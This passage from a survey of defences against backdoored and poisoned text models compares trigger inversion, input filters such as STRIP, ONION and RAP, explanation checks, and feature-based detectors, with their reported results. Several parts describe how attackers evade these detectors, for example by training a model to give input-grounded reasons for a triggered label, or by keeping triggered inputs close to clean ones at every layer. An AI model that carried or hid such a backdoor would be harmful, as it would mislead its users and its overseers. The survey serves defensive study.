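The search is also harder on text. As Liu and colleagues explain, an image method can start with a large trigger and let the optimiser shrink it continuously. This is hard to do with text, because words can only be removed whole. Leaving the trigger long doesn't work either, because the optimiser can easily find a long string of words that pushes every review towards one label, even in a clean model.

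Even if the defender found a good measure of trigger size, the last step of Neural Cleanse could never raise an alarm with only two classes. Suppose the smallest triggers for "positive" and "negative" had sizes 1 and 9. The median is 5 and both sizes lie 4 away from it, so the median absolute deviation is also 4. Both classes score 4 ÷ (4 × 1.4826), or 0.67, and any other pair of unequal sizes gives the same score.

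For this reason, Li and colleagues had to use a different test. They compared the two labels of each model by how many clean reviews the model misclassified with the best candidate triggers and how confident it was in those mistakes. These measures separated the five infected labels from the other fifteen. The result is encouraging, but it comes from ten small models and a single trigger phrase.

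### Which obstacles belong to text

Images have some form of nearly all these difficulties:

| Obstacle | Where it comes from | In images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients stop before the input | Discreteness | Absent, because they reach the pixels |
| The optimised input matches nothing real | Discreteness | Slight, because pixel values only need rounding |
| Too many candidates to try | Discreteness | Even more candidates, but gradients guide the search |
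| Ordinary content pushes towards a class | Meaning | Milder |
| "Small" is hard to define | Both | Milder, and serious for some triggers |
| Two classes leave no outlier | Neither | The same |

The second Penn State obstacle, the number of candidates, follows largely from the first. A 4×4 patch of grey pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take about 3 × 10³⁸ forms, far more than the 27 trillion possible three-token triggers. An image search doesn't have to try them all, because gradients indicate how to adjust the pixels. A text search that restored useful gradients would therefore ease both obstacles.

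The same difficulty appears in research unrelated to backdoors. *TIGER* (2026) concerns attackers who reconstruct private training data from the gradients shared during training. Direct optimisation has worked especially well there for images. For text, the optimised embeddings again have to match real tokens, and the search space grows with the vocabulary and the length of the text. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the input itself, and that it would also arise with an LSTM that looks up its embeddings in a table.

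Neural Cleanse can also mistake the natural features of a class for a trigger in images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the method reconstructed a "trigger" for the class "airplane" that looked like an actual airplane, the visual counterpart of "terrible". The paper also notes that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu (2022) reports that existing scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean image models from the TrojAI programme. The penalty on mask size gives an image method some protection against such errors, because a recognisable airplane usually needs more pixels than a small sticker, but it offers no such protection in text when a single word can carry an entire opinion.

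Trigger size isn't always a good guide in images either. An attacker can use a change of artistic style as the trigger, which alters pixels all over the picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, found that methods that look for a small fixed pattern fail to detect models with this kind of trigger. Size is still a useful guide for patches and stickers, but static text triggers have no equally simple measure.

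So the strongest reason for separate methods is that a search on text has to choose words from a vocabulary. PICCOLO and the method of Shen and colleagues both make that choice differentiable. A differentiable search can still return "terrible", though, and a defender who finds a word that forces a label must then decide whether an attacker planted it, the model learned it as a shortcut, or its ordinary meaning fits the label.

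## ONION and RAP: checking each incoming sentence

A defender who checks inputs as they arrive only has to decide whether a particular sentence contains the trigger, without searching a vocabulary for it. STRIP, the overlay method, already did this well for images in 2019. RAP modifies STRIP to work on text, while ONION uses a language model to measure how naturally a sentence reads, which image defenders had no equivalent for.

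### Blending pictures

Attackers want a trigger that works on any picture. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) realised that such a trigger keeps working even when someone corrupts the rest of the picture, and that defenders can use this to detect it.

Their example is a network that reads handwritten digits. They stamped a square in the corner of 600 of about 50,000 training images and labelled them all as 7. The network then read 98.86% of clean digits correctly and classified 99.86% of stamped digits as 7. To check an incoming 8, the defender blends it with other digits, such as a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. If the 8 is clean, the prediction varies with the digit blended in, but if it has the square, the network classifies every blend as 7.

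The defender measures this with entropy. For each blended copy, the defender calculates −p × log₂ p for every class, where p is the probability that the network gives to that class, and adds up the results:

entropy of an input = average over its copies of Σ (−p × log₂ p)

If the network is evenly split between two digits on a blended copy, the copy's entropy is 1. If it gives 99% to 7 and 1% to one other digit, the entropy is about 0.08. The defender flags inputs whose average entropy across copies is below a threshold. Entropy measures how undecided the network is about each copy, not whether the copies get different labels, so the method relies on the network being unsure about blends of clean digits.

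Gao and colleagues call the false positive rate the false rejection rate, and the share of triggered inputs that go undetected the false acceptance rate. With the false rejection rate set at 1%, the overall false acceptance rate was below 1%. Both rates were zero on two of the three datasets, one of them German road signs. Large triggers, which made Neural Cleanse less effective, don't weaken this method. It needs only the network's output probabilities and a small set of clean images, not access to the network's parameters.

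### Swapping words is a poor substitute

The text version of STRIP replaces a randomly chosen share of the words in each copy with words from other texts. This can remove a text trigger completely, whereas blending images only fades the trigger. If the attacker inserted one trigger word and the defender replaces 40% of the words in each of 20 copies, about 8 copies will lose the trigger, and the model's predictions for those will be as uncertain as for clean text. Replacing fewer words preserves more triggers, but it also leaves clean reviews easy to classify, so their entropy falls too.

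In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried shares between 5% and 90%. The best share ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the dataset and the trigger. A defender who hasn't seen the trigger can't choose the share this way. Even with the best share, and about 1% false rejections, STRIP let through between 1% and 88% of triggered texts. Yang and colleagues inserted only one trigger word or sentence in each text, as a careful attacker would, and they point out that STRIP's designers had assumed several trigger words.

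### A word that the defender prepares

RAP also disturbs the input, but it adds a word and leaves the others in place, including any trigger. The added word has to noticeably lower the probability of "positive" for a clean positive review, but barely change it for a negative review that a trigger has made the model label positive.

Yang and colleagues expected that such a word could exist because the model learns to ignore the text around the trigger. It does so because the poisoned reviews have little in common except the trigger and the label. When the researchers inserted the trigger "cf" into 200 random words, a model for Amazon reviews still gave the target label 99.6% of the time.

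They found it very hard, and sometimes impossible, to find an existing word that lowered the probability for all clean reviews by a controlled amount. So they make one. They choose a rare word and use gradients to adjust its embedding, leaving the rest of the model alone. If d is the fall in the probability of "positive" when the word is added, they minimise the average of this sum over clean positive reviews:

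max(0, 0.1 − d) + max(0, d − 0.3)

The sum is zero when the fall is between 0.1 and 0.3. The fall has an upper limit because a very strong word might also overcome the trigger.

An optimised embedding usually matches no real word. This made it hard to search for triggers, but it is harmless in RAP because the defender writes the embedding into the rare word's row of the embedding table and can then insert that word like any other.

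At run time, the defender classifies each text twice, with and without the prepared word. Suppose adding the word lowers a clean review's "positive" score by 0.17, from 0.97 to 0.80, but lowers a triggered review's score by only 0.01, from 0.99 to 0.98. A defender who rejects any text whose score falls by less than 0.08 would accept the first review and reject the second. To keep false rejections to 1%, the defender sets this threshold at the value that 1% of the falls on clean reviews lie below.

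RAP requires more access than STRIP because the defender must be able to edit the embedding table. It also protects one label at a time, such as "not spam" in an email filter, so the defender must repeat the preparation for each label they want to protect.

Yang and colleagues also show that a suitable word must exist if, roughly, two conditions hold: a small change in the embedding causes a large fall on every clean input, and the trigger works on any input that the model would otherwise put in another class. The test with random words supports the second condition. An attacker could undermine the first by training the model to resist disturbance on clean text too, which they name as an open problem.

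### Removing the word that doesn't belong

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examines the sentence rather than the classifier's behaviour. A string like "cf" raises a sentence's perplexity, which the paper calculates with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely words.

ONION removes one word at a time and calculates the perplexity again. The suspicion score of word i is

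fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. Qi and colleagues give the example "I really love cf this 3D movie". Suppose its perplexity is 420. With invented numbers for the rest, the scores might be:

| Word removed | Perplexity without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | 445 | −25 |
| really | 430 | −10 |
| love | 510 | −90 |
| cf | 95 | 325 |
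| this | 460 | −40 |
| 3D | 370 | 50 |
| movie | 480 | −60 |

Most scores are negative because removing the word makes the sentence read worse. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. With a threshold of 100, it deletes only "cf". With a threshold of 0, which Qi and colleagues suggest for defenders who have no clean text for tuning, it would also delete "3D".

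ONION cleans inputs rather than rejecting them. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) proposes a detector that uses a model's internal features. For comparison, the paper also turns ONION into a detector by using the change in perplexity to score the whole input.

Some ordinary words score as high as triggers. In Qi and colleagues' examples, the trigger "mb" scored 86.88, while "soccer", in a film review with no trigger, scored 86.90. Any threshold low enough to remove "mb" would also remove "soccer".

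### How much the two methods stop

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on datasets of film reviews (SST-2), offensive tweets (OffensEval) and news topics (AG News). They used rare words, common words and a fixed sentence as triggers to attack BERT and a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads text in both directions). On average, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 points and clean accuracy by about 1 point. It worked on both models, as one would expect, since it doesn't use the classifier's internals.

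Many attacks still succeed after a fall of 56 points. On film reviews, ONION reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger against BERT from 100% to about 40%. This is partly because Qi and colleagues had tuned the threshold to protect clean accuracy. Setting it to 0 increased the average fall in attack success on film reviews from about 44 points to 58, but it also increased the average loss of clean accuracy from about 1.4 points to 2.15.

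Qi and colleagues also tracked which words ONION deleted in the rare-word attack on BERT. ONION removed the trigger from 690 of 912 triggered reviews, and the attack then succeeded on 18% of them. In the other 222, the attack always succeeded, however many ordinary words ONION had deleted. Of 1,821 clean reviews, 71% lost no words. Accuracy was 90.3% on clean reviews that lost nothing and 83.3% on those that lost one word, which casts doubt on Qi and colleagues' conclusion that wrongly deleting words has little effect. Some of that gap may exist because oddly worded reviews are harder to classify anyway.

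Yang and colleagues then compared RAP with ONION and STRIP on BERT, using three review datasets (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon) and two datasets of comments labelled for toxicity (Twitter and Jigsaw). They tested three attacks. One used a rare word as the trigger, another used a rare word and altered only that word's embedding, and the third used a long neutral sentence. Without a defence, every attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The table gives some of the false acceptance rates, measured with false rejection rates near 1%. For ONION, a triggered text counts as accepted if it still gets the target label after cleaning.

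| Dataset and trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, rare word | 3.9% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| IMDB, sentence | 27.8% | 99.2% | 1.4% |
| Yelp, rare word | 31.4% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon, sentence | 1.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Twitter, rare word | 10.7% | 52.2% | 0.0% |
| Jigsaw, altered embedding | 68.8% | 27.2% | 9.7% |

The Jigsaw result was RAP's worst in this comparison. RAP also remained effective when the user had first fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean data, with false acceptance rates between 0% and 9%.

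ONION did badly on Twitter because insults, like trigger words, are rare. It deletes both, and the classifier then correctly finds nothing offensive in what remains, which is the result the attacker wanted. On IMDB reviews, ONION let through 7.7% of rare-word attacks when Yang and colleagues allowed 1% false rejections, but 10.1% when they allowed 5%, probably because it was then also deleting the words that made negative reviews negative.

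The methods also differ in how much computation they need. RAP classifies each text twice, and STRIP classifies it 21 times. ONION classifies it once, but also runs GPT-2 on the whole text and again with each word removed, which takes about 230 runs for an average IMDB review. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) measured an average of 1.52 seconds per text for ONION. It also reports that ONION cannot defend IMDB reviews at all, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.7% in the table. Differences in how the two teams attacked and tuned the models might explain this.

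### Triggers that read well

The sentence trigger for IMDB was "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend." This is an ordinary sentence in a film review, and GPT-2 does not assign it a high perplexity. Deleting any single word barely lowers the perplexity, and may raise it, so no word stands out. ONION would have to flag the whole sentence to remove the trigger, but it scores only individual words.

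In Qi and colleagues' own tests, ONION did somewhat better when the trigger was an inserted sentence, because removing a word or two sometimes breaks the trigger. The attack still succeeded about 76% of the time on film reviews with BERT.

Triggers based on syntax or style are even harder to find because no word is out of place. When the attacker rewrites a sentence as "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", the trigger is the order of the clauses, and deleting "when" or "pleasure" would only damage the sentence. Qi and colleagues admit that ONION struggles with such triggers. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) also explains that the change in perplexity no longer reveals the trigger.

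RAP doesn't depend on the trigger reading badly, so it should have a better chance. Yang and colleagues argue that their analysis extends to dynamic triggers, because it applies to whichever version of the trigger appears in a given text. They didn't test this, and another team's results are discouraging.

### Disturbing the model instead of the text

*BDMMT* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2023) avoids the difficulty of altering words by altering the model instead. A model's parameters are numbers, so a defender can change them slightly in a text model just as in an image model, and researchers had already used such changes to detect triggered images. Much as in STRIP, the defender expects a trigger to keep forcing its label after the change, and the prediction for a clean text to be less stable.

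The method has four steps:

1. The defender collects clean texts, invents triggers of three kinds (altered characters, chosen words and generated sentences) and retrains a copy of the model with each. If the model already had a backdoor, each copy now has two.
2. The defender makes 100 damaged versions, or mutants, of each copy, for example by swapping randomly chosen neurons or reversing the sign of their outputs.
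3. For any text, the defender records how much the predicted probability changes between a copy and each of its mutants, which gives a list of 100 numbers.
4. A small network learns to tell triggered texts from clean ones by these lists, using the defender's own triggers as examples. The defender rejects a text if the network flags its list from any of the three copies.

For triggers based on style, Wei and colleagues used one retrained copy, with poetry as the defender's style. They compared the method with the three older ones on BERT. Each cell shows the percentage of triggered texts caught, followed by the percentage of clean texts wrongly flagged:

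| Trigger and dataset | STRIP | ONION | RAP | BDMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letters, IMDB | 87 / 5 | 79 / 11 | 0 / 5 | 100 / 3 |
| Three common words in one sentence, IMDB | 6 / 5 | 95 / 19 | 6 / 6 | 89 / 4 |
| Generated sentences, IMDB | 14 / 5 | 59 / 57 | 3 / 5 | 97 / 2 |
| Biblical style, SST-2 | 16 / 5 | 6 / 12 | 1 / 5 | 92 / 5 |

When the two numbers in a cell are about equal, the detector does no better than chance. The older methods are close to chance against generated sentences, and STRIP is only slightly better than chance against the biblical style. BDMMT's results vary more outside this table. It caught only 48% of hate-speech examples rewritten as song lyrics, and it wrongly flagged 18% of clean texts in the news-topic test with lookalike letters.

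RAP's failure in the second row is puzzling. The trigger was a sentence about watching a movie on a computer after dinner, similar to the cinema sentence that RAP caught almost every time in Yang and colleagues' tests. The newer attack differs in requiring three particular words to occur together. But RAP also caught none of the lookalike letters on IMDB and 99.9% of them on AG News. Such a large difference suggests that RAP is sensitive to how a team sets it up, and Wei and colleagues were running it for comparison with their own method.

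BDMMT also achieved its good results under generous conditions. The defender had 30% of the original training set plus the whole validation set, which for IMDB means up to 32,500 reviews. Checking one text against the first three kinds of trigger takes about 300 predictions, compared with two for RAP. The defender's triggers also closely resembled the attacker's. For example, both sides produced their sentences with the same type of generator, using different settings. The tests show that the method can recognise an unseen trigger of a familiar kind, but an attacker who invents a new kind might still evade it.

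### Checking the stated reasons

A BERT classifier returns only probabilities, but a large language model can also give a reason for its label, which a defender can then inspect. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, compare several checks for a defender who sees only the model's written answers. They describe two earlier ones:

- BBCaL makes a series of altered versions of the input and measures whether the label stays the same. It needs only the label, and it is a fairly close relative of STRIP.
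- Chain-of-Scrutiny asks the model to write out its reasoning and tests whether the reasoning supports the final answer.

Their own method, Groundedness Drift, prompts the model for a label and a short reason, then measures whether the reason uses the input's words. The first score is the share of the reason's content words that also occur in the input. The second is the reason's similarity to the closest clause in the input, with rare words counting more. The drift is 1 minus the larger score.

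For example, a model might label the invented review "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat" as "negative" and give the reason "the jokes fall flat". Every content word of the reason is in the review, so the drift is 0. If a trigger forces the label "positive" and the model gives the reason "charming, heartfelt performances", none of those words are in the review and the drift is close to 1. The defender sets a threshold for each label from 256 clean examples, aiming to send 5% of clean inputs to a human reviewer.

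Liu and Zou poisoned two models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with four kinds of inserted words and sentences on five datasets. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at least 98.7% of the time. With Groundedness Drift, 2% or less of the attacks got through in 37 of the 40 combinations, and the method never wrongly flagged more than 3.7% of clean inputs. All three exceptions involved news topics on Qwen. In the worst case, which used a trigger designed to fit its context, half of the attacks got through, compared with 1% for the same attack on Mistral.

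The older methods did far worse at the same nominal false-alarm rate. ONION let through 93% of one attack on film reviews and 76% of another. Chain-of-Scrutiny let through at least 88% in 36 of the 40 combinations and 42% in its best combination, while BBCaL stopped almost nothing.

The comparison is harsher on the last two methods, BBCaL and Chain-of-Scrutiny, than it looks, because in some tests their scores contained information that the threshold did not use. Liu and Zou had adapted both methods to this task. BBCaL's scores take only a few values, so many inputs tied at the threshold and the method often flagged nothing, clean or triggered. On one attack on news topics, its ROC-AUC was 0.075, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and reversing the score would have given 0.925. Chain-of-Scrutiny reached an ROC-AUC of 0.92 on one attack on toxic comments but stopped none of it.

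In these tests, the attacker had poisoned only the label. Liu and Zou also trained Qwen to give the target label together with a reason that draws on the input. On news topics, Groundedness Drift then missed 69% to 92% of attacks, even when the defender accepted 10% false alarms. A second check, which takes more computation, asks the model for exact quotations, then classifies the quotations alone, the text without them, and separate parts of the text. It missed 46% to 63% of attacks. The backdoored model still supplies all the evidence for this check, and the passage it quotes may be the attacker's own trigger sentence.

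## Detectors that read a model's internal features

An attacker can train a model to give a convincing reason for a wrong label, but the trigger still has to change the numbers inside the network to produce that label. Some detectors examine a hidden representation, the list of numbers that one of the network's layers produces for an input. The first two methods of this kind, both from 2018, are for a defender who has a training set and suspects that someone has tampered with it.

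### Two groups under one label

A poisoned photograph of a stop sign and a genuine photograph of a speed limit sign get the same label, but for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected this difference to show in the network's last hidden layer. Their method, activation clustering, has five steps:

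1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the last hidden layer's output.
3. Sort the records by label.
4. Compress each record to 10 numbers.
5. Split each label's records into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each record to the nearer one.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data contains poison, so the defender needs a further test. Chen and colleagues tried three:

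- **Size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70/30 at worst. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller cluster usually held about 15% of it.
- **Silhouette score.** For each example, a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b the average distance to the other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all examples. It is close to 1 for well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
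- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without one of the clusters and uses it to classify the examples left out. The score is the number that get their original label divided by the number that get the most common other label. A score below 1 suggests poison.

Reclassification worked best, though it requires training another network. In one test, the attacker had altered images of 9s and relabelled them as 0s. The new network classified 1% of the removed cluster as 0 and 90% as 9, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of about 0.01. Across ten classes, poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54.

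With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when clustering the raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% on both road signs and film reviews. The poisoned film reviews were positive reviews relabelled as negative, with the signature "travelerthehorse" added at the end as the trigger. The reviews labelled negative split into clusters of 4,798 and 479. Typical words in the smaller cluster included the signature, "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews.

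So activation clustering covered text from the start. But the text experiment used one dataset, one very conspicuous trigger and a convolutional network.

### The direction of greatest spread

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also compare the representations of examples that share a label, but they look for a direction instead of clusters. They subtract the average representation from each example's representation R(x), then find the direction v along which the results vary most. Each example gets the score

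τ = ((R(x) − average) · v)²

which is its squared distance from the average along v. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch.

Suppose that 90 clean examples lie at 0 along some direction and 10 poisoned ones lie at 10. The average is 1, so each clean example's score, its squared distance from the average, is 1, and each poisoned example's score is 81. The poisoned examples also make this direction easier to find because they add variance along it. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and the two groups' averages are a distance d apart, the extra variance along the line between them is ε(1 − ε)d², which here is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9. If the extra variance is large enough, v, the direction of greatest variance, points roughly along that line.

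Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all the examples if d² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where d is the distance between the two groups' averages, σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. The guarantee requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart with 10% poison and about 24.5σ apart with 1%. Tran and colleagues call the constant 6 somewhat arbitrary, but the condition gets harder to meet as poison becomes rarer.

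They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class. In most runs, fewer than 10 poisoned images remained after the removal step. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

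The method removes examples from every class without determining whether the class is poisoned. The number it removes from each class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects. A defender who allows for 500 would discard 750 images per class, even from clean classes. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed in these tests, but it might fall more with a small dataset.

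Both teams also checked whether natural variety within a class would interfere with detection. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets", and both methods still found the poisoned examples.

Later work on images found limits to these methods. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clean and poisoned representations separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. This is somewhat at odds with Tran and colleagues' results, since their triggers included single pixels. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on natural trojans, which are shortcuts that clean models learn by themselves. Silhouette scores didn't distinguish sets containing images that exploited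 these shortcuts from entirely clean sets.

### Filtering a text dataset with CUBE

In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), Cui, Yuan and colleagues found that research on text had paid little attention to defending against poisoned datasets. They built OpenBackdoor, a toolkit that reproduces 12 attacks and 5 defences for text models, and added their own defence, CUBE, which closely resembles activation clustering. According to *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), CUBE clusters all the training data by representation and removes the outliers. The defender then trains on the remaining data.

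Cui and colleagues report that CUBE removes poisoned examples effectively. Their benchmark for poisoned datasets uses BERT with four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a writing style. They also measured how each trigger changes film reviews. Perplexity is the average change, and similarity to the original is on a scale where 100 means the same meaning:

| Trigger | Change in perplexity | Similarity |
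|---|---|---|
| Rare word | +413 | 93 |
| Sentence | −142 | 84 |
| Syntax | −167 | 66 |
| Style | +228 | 59 |

The syntactic trigger makes the text more predictable on average, so a perplexity filter can't easily flag it. The similarity scores may not reflect the backdoor, because rewriting a review in a new syntax or style changes it considerably, and that alone might move its representation away from the others. A detector could then separate the poisoned examples without detecting the backdoor itself. Such a detector would still be useful for cleaning a dataset, but it might also discard unpoisoned text in an unusual style.

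The benchmark also varies which examples the attacker poisons. In a "clean label" attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label. This should make the attack harder to detect with activation clustering, because Chen and colleagues attribute the separation between poisoned and clean examples partly to poisoned examples resembling their original class. A positive review with a trigger and the label "positive" is still correctly labeled, so the reclassification test would probably pass it as clean.

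### Distance from clean text at every layer

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* proposes DAN, a detector for defenders who have downloaded a model but have no access to its training data. DAN checks each input as it arrives and needs a small set of clean, labelled text for comparison.

BERT has 12 layers, and each produces a row of numbers for the marker token at the start of the input. DAN uses these 12 rows:

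1. At each layer, the defender calculates the average row for each class of clean text, and the covariance, which describes how the rows vary around those averages.
2. For a new input, the defender measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average at each layer. This distance counts a deviation as larger if clean text rarely varies in that direction.
3. The defender subtracts the typical distance for clean text at that layer and divides by its standard deviation, so that layers with large numbers don't dominate.
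4. The largest of the 12 results is the input's score, and the defender rejects inputs that score above a threshold.

The distance in step 2 is the smallest value of (f − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − c) over the classes, where f is the input's row at some layer, c is the average row of a class and Σ is the covariance.

The fourth step matters because different attacks show up at different depths. The table gives the ROC-AUC of the distance at single layers, for BERT models trained on film reviews:

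| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.54 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Kurita and colleagues' attack | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| One altered embedding | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

A detector that used only the last layer, as activation clustering does, would do little better than guessing against the third attack. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, detectors using only the last layer missed an average of 70% of triggered reviews across these four attacks, compared with 23% for those using only the sixth layer and 0.8% for DAN.

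Across six attacks, DAN missed an average of 0.5% of triggered texts on short film reviews (SST-2), 3.1% on IMDB and 9.5% on Twitter. RAP, the best of the older methods, missed 9.3%, 13.6% and 18.6%. DAN also runs the model only once per input. Its results varied more on other transformers. On DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, it missed 45% of attacks that used a fixed sentence.

An attacker who knows about DAN can train the model to keep triggered text close to clean text at every layer. Triggered texts still stood out at some layers, so DAN caught all but 1.5% of rare-word attacks and 10.2% of sentence attacks. Hiding triggered texts at the last layer alone did not work.

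### Syntax and style

All six of those attacks insert words or sentences. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) retested DAN with syntactic and stylistic triggers as well. Its syntactic trigger puts a subordinate clause first, as in "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The paper also introduced a score called NAS. The defender records the mean and standard deviation of every output neuron's value in every transformer layer on clean text. A new input's score is the share of neurons whose values lie within three standard deviations of their means, and a low score is suspicious.

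These are the ROC-AUCs averaged over Yi and colleagues' four datasets (film reviews, Yelp reviews, hate speech and news topics):

| Trigger | STRIP | RAP | DAN | NAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Sentence | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Style | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Syntax | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

STRIP and RAP perform close to chance on style and syntax triggers, while both feature methods do well. DAN does better on these triggers than on inserted words, perhaps partly because rewriting changes so much of the text.

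DAN scored surprisingly low on inserted text, though. On SST-2, its ROC-AUC was only 0.70 for rare words and 0.65 for a sentence. In the original tests on the same dataset, DAN missed no rare-word attacks at a false alarm rate of about 5%, which implies an ROC-AUC of at least about 0.95. The two papers share an author, so unfamiliarity with DAN probably doesn't explain the gap. The exact triggers differed, and other training details may have too.

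### What carries over from images

Yi and colleagues argue that neuron values suit defenders better than words because they are continuous. Their method repairs suspicious inputs by pulling each neuron's value back into a range typical of clean text, which is a much finer adjustment than deleting a word.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are the most direct evidence that feature methods move easily between images and text. The researchers used the same clustering steps on digits, road signs and film reviews, and changed only the summary for human readers, from an average image to a list of typical words. Feature detectors use only the representations that real inputs produce, so they avoid the conversion back to words that hampers trigger inversion.

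Continuity can't be the whole explanation. Pixels are continuous too, but both 2018 teams failed to separate poisoned images from clean ones using raw pixels. Tran and colleagues think training amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger is a strong clue to the label. That reason applies equally to a sticker in an image and a rare word in a text.

Moving to a transformer requires some new choices about which features to use. A convolutional image classifier produces one feature vector per image at its last hidden layer, but BERT produces one for every token at every layer, or about 600 for a 50-token review. DAN keeps only the 12 vectors for the [CLS] token. The choice of layer also matters for image classifiers. Tran and colleagues chose a layer near the end because using it removed the most poisoned examples on average, but many of the later layers worked. In BERT, the best layer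 depends much more on the attack.

Transformers also give detectors a signal that older networks without attention lack. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) found that triggers draw attention away from other words. In one backdoored model, part of an attention layer focused on "brilliant" in a clean sentence but on the trigger "entirely" after Lyu inserted it. Lyu's AttenTD detector uses this shift to identify backdoored models. Lyu also designed an attack that strengthens the shift during training yet leaves average attention patterns much like those of other models.

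### Models without a fixed set of labels

Activation clustering and spectral signatures compare examples that share a label, and DAN measures the distance to the nearest class. A model that answers questions in free text has no short list of labels, so the defender has to find another way to group the examples. If the model reads from left to right, a marker token at the start can't gather information from the words after it, so the defender also has to read the features at a later position.

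*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) tested CUBE on Vicuna-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. On WebQA, a question-answering dataset, CUBE's clusters had negative silhouette scores, meaning that examples tended to lie closer to another cluster than to their own. CUBE also wrongly marked many clean examples as poisoned. The paper's own filter, GraCeFul, separated poisoned examples from clean ones more clearly. This result covers one dataset and comes from the developers of a rival method, but it suggests that clustering that works on classifiers won't necessarily work on models that generate text.

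The attacks are changing as well. *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark for models that generate text, includes attacks that manipulate the hidden states these detectors read.

### The need for triggered examples

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and CUBE need the poisoned training data. Cui and colleagues therefore consider filtering suitable only when the attacker releases a dataset rather than a finished model. DAN and NAS work on finished models, but only once a triggered input arrives, so a defender can't use them to rule out a backdoor in a newly downloaded model.

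A defender who has no inputs containing the trigger can try guessing it. TABDet, another of Lyu's detectors, runs a large set of candidate triggers through a model and looks for abnormal output scores. In Lyu's tests, backdoored models still behaved differently from clean ones when this set replaced the real trigger. The approach should be weaker against a trigger based on syntax or style, which a list of candidate words can't easily reproduce.

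## PICCOLO and DBS: making the search for trigger words differentiable

A prepared list of candidate triggers contains only the words its author thought of. The alternative is to derive the candidates from the suspect model, as Neural Cleanse does for images. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to do this for text classifiers, trains a second network to generate the candidates.

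### A network that writes candidates

The second network, the generator, takes a text and writes an altered version. The defender doesn't need real reviews, because the generator trains on strings of 15 words drawn at random from the classifier's vocabulary. It learns to keep most of the original words, to make the classifier give the suspected target label, and to make the same change to every text. The last aim matters because a trigger works on almost any input, while most changes of wording work on only a few. When Azizi and colleagues left out that aim, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models.

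Gradients have to pass from the classifier back to the generator, but they can't pass through the choice of a single word. During training, the classifier therefore receives the generator's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary instead of one chosen word. PICCOLO and DBS later used the same idea without a generator.

After training, the defender collects the words that the generator adds and keeps the combinations that flip the label of at least 60% of a set of nonsense texts. Clean models have such combinations too, so T-Miner then compares each combination's representation in the last hidden layer with those of 1,000 random phrases that already get the target label. If any combination is an outlier, the defender flags the model.

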